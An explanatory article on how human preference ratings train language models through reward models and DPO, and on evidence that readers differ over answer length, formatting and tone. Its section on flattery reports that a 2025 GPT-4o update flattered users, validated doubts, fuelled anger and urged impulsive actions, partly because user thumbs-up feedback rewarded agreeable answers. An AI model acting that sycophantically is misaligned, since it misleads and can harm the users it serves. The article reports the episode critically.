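# Differing Reader Preferences for Length and Tone, and the Limits of Human Feedback as a Single Training Signal

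## How does human feedback become a training signal?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. At that stage it does little more than continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a Meta model that had only this first training. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about Florida's governorship, executive orders and calendar trivia. Developers therefore train such a model further so that it answers questions in ways people like. Much of this training uses human feedback, which means that people read answers and record which ones they prefer. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns those judgments into one score per answer and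 trains the model to write answers that score highly. Readers differ in how much detail they want and which tones they tolerate, so the score is partly an average of conflicting tastes.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a disagreement over length with two answers to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The example comes from MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 comparisons built mostly on requests that real users had typed into chatbots. One answer is 53 words long and opens with the point that the choice depends on the recipient's taste. The other is 356 words long and goes through a numbered list of factors, starting with style. Both are defensible because the question has no single right answer. Someone standing in a shop probably wants the short one, but someone who has never bought jewellery and has a week to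 decide may well want the list, because it raises considerations they would have missed.

### From a judgment to a label

A rater is a paid worker or volunteer user who judges model answers. Usually, the rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The two answers and the rater's choice form a preference pair. Comparisons are popular because, as Lambert points out, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. They also work where nobody could write a rule for correctness, as with two poems about a goldfish.

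A rater chooses the better of two answers, which can be a sensible choice even when both are wrong. What a model can learn from these comparisons therefore depends on which answers the developer includes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may teach a model coarse habits of format or refusal but nothing subtle about truthfulness.

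Raters often supply more than a choice between two answers. A common scale has five points, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic, the company behind Claude, used an eight-point scale in its early work, which didn't allow ties. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only its direction. Meta used the strength for its Llama 2 models, by requiring a wider gap in scores where the rater's preference was strong, but dropped this method for Llama 3 when the gains shrank. Developers also reduce rankings to pairwise choices. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF, raters ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers yielded 36 pairs.

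A second reduction happens when several people judge the same pair. According to Zhang and colleagues, the standard practice is to merge their labels by majority vote. In MultiPref, four raters judged each pair. If three prefer the long necklace answer and one prefers the short one, the merged label is "long preferred", the same label a unanimous vote would produce. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent systems are deliberately designed to merge votes this way, on the view that disagreement is only noise. MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a similar collection from Nvidia, were also first published with only merged labels, and the first release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs on which raters disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues had to get the individual judgments from the collections' creators before they could study the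 disagreements.

Ordinary users produce labels too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update, soon withdrawn, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals used in training. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the training material and says that chats on which a user clicked a feedback button may go into training.

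### From labels to a score

No rater can judge every answer a model might write, so developers train a stand-in. A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer changed so that it outputs a number instead of a next word. It takes in a prompt and an answer and gives back a score. To fit those scores to the raters' choices, developers need a rule connecting the two, and the standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model:

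P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the long necklace answer scores 1 point more than the short one. Then σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a rater will prefer the long answer about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same result as scores of −2 and −3.

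Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from raters' choices. For each preference pair, the developer computes a penalty, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the reward model already scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one. If the long answer scores 1 point higher, each rater who chose it adds 0.31 to the total penalty, and each rater who chose the short one adds 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce this total. If 73 raters in 100 chose the long answer and nothing else affected the scores, the total would be lowest when the long answer scored almost exactly 1 point higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* correctly describes this process as logistic regression on differences in reward.

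A reward model uses the same parameters to compute every score, so a rater's choice between two answers about necklaces also slightly changes the scores of lists and long answers on other subjects. This makes the model useful on text no rater has seen, but it also means that a preference expressed on one kind of question can affect scores on another.

### One score for every reader

The formula contains r_A and r_B but no term for who is reading. Using it assumes that each answer has a single underlying score, the same for everyone. On this assumption, a rater perceives each score plus some random error, drawn afresh each time, and picks the answer that seems to score higher. When the gap between the scores is 1, the 27% of judgments that favour the short answer count as cases in which the error outweighed the gap. As Halpern and colleagues point out, this treats raters as interchangeable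 and their conflicting preferences as noisy readings of a common truth.

A very different population would produce the same figures. Suppose 73 of 100 readers always want the long answer and the other 27 always want the short one, with no error. The best-fitting gap is again about 1. Giving everybody the long answer is the right policy for the first population, but in the second it always leaves 27 people with the answer they like less. The fitted score is the same for both populations, and its effect on conflicting tastes during training follows from that.

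Researchers who work on these methods don't take the assumption literally. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists ways it fails, including differences between raters and circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, which no set of single scores can reproduce. The assumption still has some merit, because raters get tired, misread instructions and lack expertise, so some of their disagreement is error. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind have succeeded on tasks where raters largely agree. How well the assumption suits a question like the one about the necklace depends on how much of the disagreement is error and how much is taste.

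### From a score to a model's behaviour

Once the reward model is trained, the last stage of RLHF repeats three steps. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model gives each answer a single overall score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used surprisingly few prompts, about 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

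Left to run freely, the loop would find odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with, and maximize

average score − β × KL(new model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how much that movement costs. This objective has an exact solution, which Raheja and Pochhi write out: the ideal new model multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write either necklace answer, and the long one scores 1 point more. With β at 1, the new model writes the long answer 73% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.5 the share is 88%. With β at 0.1 it is above 99.9%. Real training only approximates this ideal, but the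 arithmetic explains why a modest lead in the score can end up as a near-uniform habit.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution, which gives the ideal model's probabilities in terms of the scores, to give the scores in terms of the probabilities. An answer's score is then β times the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Putting that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a penalty that the developer can apply directly to the language model. Each preference pair then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. DPO needs less compute and is much easier to get working, and Meta used it for Llama 3. But it learns from the same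 pairs through the same formula, so it also assumes that an answer has one score for every reader.

Developers can also replace the human rater with an LLM judge, a language model that receives a prompt, two answers and some instructions, and picks the better answer. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a judge's costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while machine data has low noise and high bias. A judge is consistent, but its biases, such as favoring its own answers, show up systematically in whatever developers train on its choices. Leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Developers now routinely use judges to score finished models, though public leaderboards also use people's votes.

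Human preferences are only one part of modern training. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use programs to check answers and reward the correct ones, so readers' tastes have little influence. OpenAI describes combining many reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like an answer, and notes that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Lambert thinks the preference stage is now largely about style, which is where readers are most likely to differ.

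### Style and content

An answer's style is its length, formatting, tone and wording, and its content is the information and advice it gives. Length is measured by counting words. Formatting covers headings, lists, bold type, line breaks and emojis. Tone is the attitude an answer conveys, such as warmth, formality, bluntness or flattery, and is not simple to count.

Style and content are easy to define but hard to separate in a real pair of answers. Lambert illustrates tone with two replies to a person who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply is that they'll be fine, should stop overthinking it, and should practise the slides a few times. The warm reply begins by acknowledging that the situation is stressful and the reaction normal, then recommends a single practice run and picking one or two points for the audience to remember. Because the advice differs as well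 as the tone, a rater who prefers the warm reply may like the sympathy or may think the advice is better. His illustration of formatting has the same problem, since an answer about sleeping better that uses headings and lists contains more than twice as many tips as the one-sentence answer it is compared with.

Length is the worst case because extra words usually add some content. Zhang and colleagues classify disagreements over verbosity as style, a matter of taste more than content, but they define verbosity as the level of detail, explanation or examples in an answer, and examples are ordinarily considered content. Cutting the long necklace answer to 53 words would remove most of its factors, while padding the short one to 356 would add words and perhaps nothing else. A preference pair is the same whether the rater valued the additional factors or just the appearance of thoroughness.

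Written instructions don't resolve this either. Under a widely copied set of instructions from the MT-Bench test, an LLM judge should consider an answer's depth and level of detail but should not let length influence the verdict.

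## How much do readers differ in the length and detail they want?

People who judge the same pair of answers often pick different winners, and length is the most common reason. The best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' analysis of individual judgments in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref's raters marked one answer as slightly or significantly better, or declared a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters for each, who scored every answer separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from these scores, counting a gap of one point as slight and a gap of two or more as significant.

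Preferences count as diverging if raters of the same pair preferred opposite answers and at least one of those preferences was more than slight. That happened in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who thought it significantly better. Overall agreement was weak, at 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The way the raters worked probably explains part of the gap between the collections. A HelpSteer2 rater who slightly preferred one answer could still give both a 4, which counts as a tie.

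### Why raters split

To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each collection and listed ten. Three of them then labelled another 50 pairs from each collection to check whether they agreed on the causes. The table shows the percentage of the diverging pairs they examined that had each cause. A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%.

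| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity (level of detail, explanation or examples) | 38% | 44% |
| Format (paragraphs, lists, headings) | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity (technical depth, assumed expertise) | 10% | 10% |
| A prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
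| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

The paper uses the two necklace answers as its example of verbosity. To illustrate disagreement over format, it uses a question about the hot pots of Chongqing and Chengdu. One answer covered spiciness, broth and dipping sauces in turn, while the other gave each city its own heading. For complexity, the paper uses a request to explain "Schrödinger's cat", a term the user had overheard. One answer brought in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other described more simply the absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics. A physics student and a curious teenager could reasonably prefer different answers.

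Raters' preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs, and verbosity played a part in 38% of those. Length therefore helped divide raters on roughly 15% of all pairs, or one in seven. The same calculation for HelpSteer2 gives about one in ten. These shares are sizeable for a single feature of style, especially as raters on average lean towards longer answers, even though individuals disagree about how much detail is right.

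The shares are rough estimates. A figure of 38% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 pairs and about 13 with 50, so the difference between 38% and 44% is too small to be meaningful. The three coders also agreed only moderately, scoring just under 0.6 on the usual scale when every cause had to match. When partial matches counted, they scored 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

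A more basic problem is that the researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers, and the raters' reasons may have been different. Two answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in length, so length could explain almost any disagreement. A rater who picked the long necklace answer may have wanted one factor on its list and not cared about the other 300 words. The figures for verbosity could therefore be somewhat too high.

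### The same readers over several conversations

Disagreement over one pair of answers doesn't show whether any rater consistently prefers a certain length, because the rater who chose the short necklace answer might choose a long one on the next question. Finding out requires several judgments from each person and a record of who made them. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) published such data in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, including samples matched to the census in the United States and Britain.

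Each participant filled in a survey and then usually held six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good because they wanted to record people's own judgments. The sample is much broader than usual for this sort of data, but everyone in it speaks English and it leans white, Western and educated.

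Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to measure how much length counts. Their analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 models. For each answer they computed twelve features, including its length, its lists and headings, how closely its meaning matched the prompt, and whether it contained phrases typical of a refusal. They then fitted an equation of this form:

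rating = conversation baseline + (length weight × length) + (other weights × other features) + model effect + position effect + error

The conversation baseline accounts for whatever the answers to one prompt have in common, such as an easy question or a generous rater. The model effect accounts for each model's general quality, so length isn't credited for the quality of a good model that happens to write long answers. The length weight is how much a rating rises or falls as an answer gets longer while the other measured features stay fixed. Length is measured as the logarithm of the word count, so going from 30 words to 60 counts as much as going from 60 to 120.

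On average, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher, the largest effect of any feature. Per standard deviation, a closer match to the prompt added 3.69 points and lists and headings added 1.93, while refusal phrases lowered the score by 2.14. But length alone rarely determines which answer scores higher. The best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart, and all twelve features together accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in ratings within conversations.

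Some of the 5.56 points must be a reward for content. Participants also rated the chosen answer on particular qualities. They tended to see longer answers as more factual, more informative and covering more viewpoints, but these links were weak.

### How much the length weight varies from person to person

To compare people fairly, Chen and colleagues first divided each participant's ratings by the spread of those ratings. Otherwise, someone who used the whole slider would appear to have stronger tastes than someone who stayed near the middle. On this adjusted scale, the length weight averaged 0.23 across participants, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

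The spread in weights is large compared with the average. If the weights follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, about two thirds of people have a weight between 0.06 and 0.40. That range runs from people who barely respond to length to people who respond nearly twice as strongly as the average. Under the same assumption, about 9% of people have a weight below zero, meaning that they prefer the shorter answer when everything else measured is equal. So people in PRISM differ mostly in how strongly they favour longer answers.

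Of the twelve features, length showed the largest stable differences between people. Refusal phrases came next, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and lists and headings had one of 0.08. Chen and colleagues checked whether the length differences arose because some participants habitually write prompts that need long answers. They let the length weight vary with the length of the prompt and the type of conversation, and the spread between people hardly changed.

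It is much harder to tell which readers prefer longer answers, because there is too little data per person. A typical participant held six conversations and rated up to four opening answers in each. When Chen and colleagues estimated a person's length weight from half of those conversations and again from the other half, the two estimates had a correlation of only about 0.02. This doesn't rule out stable tastes, because when they simulated the study with real differences of the estimated size built in, the correlation was still only 0.04.

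The case for stable differences therefore rests on a statistical test across all readers. The test statistic for length was 103, while the largest value in 100 simulated datasets without stable differences was 5.7. A cruder method that makes fewer assumptions was inconclusive because its range of plausible values for the variation in length weights included zero. Stable differences in the preference for length are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

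### What readers ask for

Participants also wrote a few lines after each conversation about what had been good, bad or missing. Chen and colleagues searched these comments for phrases such as "too long" or "more detail". They found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer answers from 24%. They also found praise for brevity from 12% and praise for detail from 32%.

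Neither the 7% nor the 24% is a good estimate of how many people wanted the change. An independent coder read 222 of the comments, and the comparison suggests that the search rules caught only about a fifth of the requests in either direction, missing indirect ones such as a wish for more examples. About a quarter of the comments they flagged were false alarms. The imbalance of roughly three to one is more reliable than either percentage.

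The more often people had asked for shorter answers rather than longer ones, the less weight they gave length in later ratings. For each conversation, Chen and colleagues measured this tendency as the share of the participant's earlier conversations with a request for shorter answers minus the share with a request for longer ones. The estimated weight on length is 3.5 points lower for someone who asked for shorter answers every time than for someone who made no length requests. The average weight is 5.56, so even the person who always asked for shorter answers would still reward length a little. When the calculation uses all of a person's other conversations, including later ones, the drop is 6.16 points, slightly more than enough to cancel the average preference.

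Surprisingly, requests about length had no detectable link to the length weight in the conversations that prompted them. This may be because a reader who finds all four answers too long will complain about length no matter which one they rated highest.

### Why general priorities say so little about length

Before the conversations, the survey asked participants how important it was that a model's answers be factual and informative, helpful, well written, safe, creative, open to several viewpoints and in keeping with their own values. Once Chen and colleagues had taken the written requests into account, a participant's relative priorities among these qualities added no detectable information about their length weight.

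The most obvious reason is that length wasn't mentioned in the survey. The survey also showed little difference between people on the most popular qualities, because nearly everyone wants answers to be helpful, factual and well written. On average, respondents rated the importance of each between 87 and 90 out of 100.

Another, subtler reason is that a word like "informative" names an impression, which different features of a text can produce. Two people may both value informative answers, yet one sees an additional example as information and the other sees it as padding. Chen and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they measured the surveyed qualities both by features of the text, such as the count of numbers and names as a stand-in for factual content, and by other participants' impressions of each model. People who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models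 that others perceived as strong in it, but on average they did not favour answers that scored higher on the matching text feature. Their stated priorities were meaningful but too general to show how many words they wanted.

The one exception was that participants who put a high absolute importance on answers reflecting their values gave length 0.78 points less weight. Chen and colleagues had not anticipated this, and it may not recur in other data. They suggest asking people directly about length, which seems sensible because the written requests were informative, but knowing the requests barely improved predictions of which answer a person would choose.

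### The request matters too

The same person may want two lines about a train time and a page about a diagnosis. In PRISM, the length weight rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, so people who wrote longer prompts also rewarded longer replies more. Compared with conversations on any topic, the weight was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial subjects and 0.96 points higher in those about personal values. People may have welcomed longer replies on controversial subjects because a few lines on abortion or immigration are likely to leave out somebody's position.

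Beyond these patterns, the length weight varied about as much from one conversation to the next as from one person to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.17 in both cases. If the two sources of variation are independent and normally distributed, only about one person in eleven has a negative weight overall, but the weight is negative in about one conversation in six, because readers who usually like detail sometimes prefer a shorter response.

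The biggest limitation of these figures is that PRISM contains hardly any long answers. Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to stay within 50 words, partly to spare the participants and partly to stop differences in length from distorting the ratings. Despite this limit, the median answer was 57 words. The short necklace answer would have been an ordinary length for PRISM, but the long one is more than six times the median. A preference for 80 words over 40 is weak evidence of whether the same person wants 350. When answers are this short, another sentence often supplies something the reader needed, which would also help explain why requests for longer answers were much more common than requests for shorter ones.

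### Blind and low-vision users

A blind person listening to a description of an image can't skim it as easily as a sighted reader can skim a long answer, but may depend on it for everything in the picture. Extra length is therefore both more of a burden and more useful to blind users than to sighted readers.

The most informative study, *Describe Now* (Cheema, Seifi and Fazli, 2024), let 20 blind and low-vision people choose the length of video descriptions as they used them. The participants, aged 27 to 79, watched seven online videos of 50 to 110 seconds, on subjects from cooking to animation. At any point, they could press one key for a concise description of at most 25 words or another for a detailed one of at most 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 Vision had written both versions in advance for every second of video. The video paused while a synthetic voice read the description aloud. At an ordinary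 speaking pace, 100 words take about 40 seconds, so a detailed description could take up much more of a participant's time than an extra sentence did in PRISM.

Participants requested the concise version more often than the detailed one, a mean of 5.42 times against 3.58, or about 60% of all requests. But the standard deviations were 5.26 and 3.95, about as large as the means. Some people almost always requested the same version, while others switched depending on the video. Cheema and colleagues ran no significance tests on these counts because they doubted the patterns would hold for a larger group or for other videos. The 60% is best taken as evidence that neither length suited everybody.

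The interviews help explain the switching. Participants preferred concise descriptions for fast action, where a long pause breaks the flow, and detailed ones for heavily visual material such as film. One man said he used concise descriptions the first time he watched a do-it-yourself video and detailed ones when he went back for a particular step. Another participant complained that the description of a cooking video included other things in the kitchen that had nothing to do with the recipe.

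*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh et al., 2024) reports a smaller survey, in which eight blind and low-vision people compared short and long answers to questions about photographs. They ranked the long answer higher 75% of the time and rated its helpfulness at 2.65 out of 3 on average, against 1.93 for the short one. But in the collection that supplied these answers, the short ones averaged 1.7 words, and the long ones, written by people experienced in describing images, averaged 41. A typical long answer in this survey is therefore much closer in length to the concise option in *Describe Now* than to the detailed one. The two results are compatible if most people want more than a couple of words and many find 100 too many, though the tasks were different and both groups were small.

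Other studies with blind and low-vision users also found that the length they prefer depends on their purpose. In *SceneScout* (2025), a system that describes street-level photographs, participants preferred short and medium descriptions for previewing a route and medium and long ones for exploring an area. In *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) interviewed 28 people about images on news, shopping, dating and other sites, and found that the description they wanted depended on where the image appeared. Preferences also vary from person to person. Participants in early tests of *WanderGuide* (2025), a robot that guides blind people around buildings, fell into three groups by the level of detail they wanted, and those who mainly wished to reach a destination disliked the detailed explanations.

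Sighted raters are a poor substitute for blind and low-vision raters in judging image descriptions. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022), both groups rated 68 descriptions of images from Wikipedia articles. Blind and low-vision participants tended to rate longer descriptions higher, while sighted participants' ratings had no relationship with length. Huh and colleagues found that blind and low-vision evaluators gave extraneous details lower marks for relevance than sighted evaluators did.

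## Do readers agree on which tones and writing styles they dislike?

Readers agree less about tone and wording than you might expect from common complaints about AI prose. Heavy flattery comes closest to a shared dislike, though even that pleased the users who first tried it. Readers disagree about warmth, and the stock phrasing that puts off trained writers seems to bother other readers much less. There is less evidence here than for length, partly because a program can count words but can only estimate friendliness. Zhang and colleagues' list of the causes of disagreement has no separate entry for tone.

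### Flattery

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too flattering. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, reported that users were complaining that the chatbot sucked up to them. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday night the company was changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

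User feedback probably contributed to the flattery. OpenAI believes that the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the clicks likely made the flattery worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company calls this an early assessment, and its account gives no figures separating the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes, such as those to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations.

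Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style in general than about flattery. OpenAI sided with the users and later called that the wrong decision.

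Two explanations could reconcile the good test results with the complaints. The people who clicked thumbs-up may not have been the people who complained, or the same people may have enjoyed a compliment in one answer and grown sick of compliments after twenty. In the second case, asking raters to compare single answers would miss the dislike, because it develops only with repetition. OpenAI's account doesn't show which explanation is right.

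TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users found ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever after the rollback, although the reporter's own five tests produced different results.

### Warmth and formality

OpenAI's next big change drew the opposite complaint. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with no transition period, which surprised the software developer and blogger Willison (2025). Beebom's *OpenAI to Improve ChatGPT 5’s Personality After User Backlash* reports that many users found the new model cold and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. A day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. Business Today's *OpenAI adjusts GPT-5 personality after user pushback, restores GPT-4o for paid users* (2025) describes a flood of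 complaints between the launch and this announcement.

Altman also promised to make GPT-5 warmer, but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". OpenAI then made the model less formal and more likely to use phrases like "good question" and "great start". Its internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. But the line between warmth and flattery depends on the reader. "Good question" may seem friendly to someone who missed GPT-4o and like more flattery to someone who complained in April.

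Some people wanted GPT-4o back, while others found the same model annoying, but complaints can't show how common either view is. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and acknowledged that no single default could suit all of them. If one in a thousand complained, that would be half a million complaints, while the other 99.9% might be content or indifferent. Altman gave no figure for his claim about "most users". Counting how many subscribers went back to GPT-4o would be more informative, and Altman said OpenAI would watch its usage, but that count would leave out everyone on the free plan.

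The August complaints also covered more than warmth. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'* (2025) reports that users also objected to GPT-5's shorter answers and to being allowed fewer prompts. Altman admitted that a fault in the component that chooses between models had made GPT-5 seem much less capable on its first day. Some people may have missed the old personality only because they were used to it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users of AI companions responded to a personality update with grief. People who react that way might have objected whether the new personality was warmer or colder.

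OpenAI has kept adjusting the default tone since. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was more conversational and came with more tone settings, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update on 22 January 2026 that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational again, and one on 10 February that made it "more measured and grounded in tone". GPT-4o left ChatGPT for good on 13 February. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 21 September to 30 October 2026 list no change of tone, though GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT that October, can choose between plain text, visuals and interactive elements. One would expect these reversals if OpenAI were trying to please a divided audience with one default, but routine product adjustments could look the same.

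Warmth had a less dramatic effect when raters compared pairs of answers. *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* (Chevi, Inui and colleagues, 2025) analysed between about 1,000 and 1,500 preference pairs from each of three collections: MultiPref, ArenaPref and ChatbotArena. The study kept only pairs in which the two answers had similar meanings, used software to measure nine features of style, and estimated how each feature changed the odds that an answer won. More friendliness raised the odds by 29% in ArenaPref but had no detectable effect in the other two. A more authoritative style lowered the odds by 11% in MultiPref only. None of the nine features had a detectable effect in all three collections.

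Chevi and colleagues take this as a sign that different populations like different styles. They may be right, but the three collections also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers. A sample of this size could also miss a real effect. There is even less direct evidence on formality. OpenAI made GPT-5 less formal because users found it cold, but that doesn't show how people would judge two equally warm answers that differed only in formality.

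### Emoji, caveats and stock phrases

OpenAI's release notes are the best available record of how readers react to smaller habits of style. In January 2025, the company made GPT-4o use more emojis, perhaps especially with people who typed emojis themselves, and asked users for feedback. In March it cut back on emojis and layers of headings, and reported that early testers found the result easier to read and less cluttered. The reversal suggests that some people disliked the extra emojis, but the notes don't include any counts.

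In March 2026, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats, a change OpenAI attributed to user feedback. 9to5Mac describes the model as an attempt to fix ChatGPT's "cringe" tone. The update also cut "overly declarative phrasing", so users had apparently objected both to too many caveats and to answers that sounded too certain.

Research on hedging is also mixed. Chevi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people preferred inaccurate answers that sounded certain or left out their limitations, yet MultiPref's raters slightly disliked an authoritative style. Because caveats carry information, a general dislike of them is a poor reason to remove any particular one. For example, a nurse may not need a warning that a dose depends on body weight, but for a parent it may be the most important sentence in the answer.

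Two weeks later OpenAI tried to reduce teasers, phrases at the end of an answer that hint at more information, such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". In May it made GPT-5.5 Instant less prone to long answers full of bullet points. Later entries reverse the changes to warmth and emojis but not these two, which is weak evidence that few people miss the old habits. Readers who liked them would have had little reason to write in before the change.

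### Machine phrasing in fiction

Fiction offers better evidence, because researchers have asked trained writers and ordinary readers to judge the same passages without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and the models both had to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Both received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content.

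The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old. In the first part of the study, the models worked from the prompt alone. For the second part, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. The training data excluded the original excerpts that the writers and models had to imitate.

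Readers then saw a human passage next to an AI passage and chose either the better-written one or, when also shown the author's original, the one that better captured the author's style. The same 28 writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work. The lay readers were 516 college-educated people from Prolific. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage.

| Readers and question | AI working from a prompt | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
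|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality of writing | 27% | 58% |
| Lay readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| Lay readers, quality of writing | 57% | 70% |

The percentages for fine-tuned AI are the study's own estimates. Those for prompted AI follow from its odds ratios, which make the gap look larger than it is. For example, the study reports an odds ratio of 0.13 for the trained writers' judgments of quality and describes preferences of this size as six- to eight-fold. That ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which counts the same preference twice because readers had to choose one of the two. The trained writers chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the AI one, which is still a strong preference. Lay readers slightly preferred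 the AI passages.

Trained writers also agreed with one another far more than lay readers did. For prompted AI, their agreement on quality was 0.41 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.08 among lay readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low figure to diverse tastes, but agreement would be similarly low if many lay readers had no firm opinion and picked almost at random.

In University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon, one of the researchers, said the experts were bothered by over-explained emotions, stock metaphors and "a smoothness that did not feel earned". Lay readers gave more weight to clarity and flow, which smooth prose has, so the smoothness that bothers experts can appeal to lay readers.

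To test whether recognizable machine phrasing explained the trained writers' dislike, the researchers ran every passage through Pangram, a program that detects AI text. It flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted passages, the higher the detector score, the less often trained writers chose the passage, while lay readers didn't penalize high-scoring passages. Clichés explained only about 16% of the link between detector scores and the trained writers' choices, and three measured features of style together explained about 25%, so most of what put these writers off is still unidentified.

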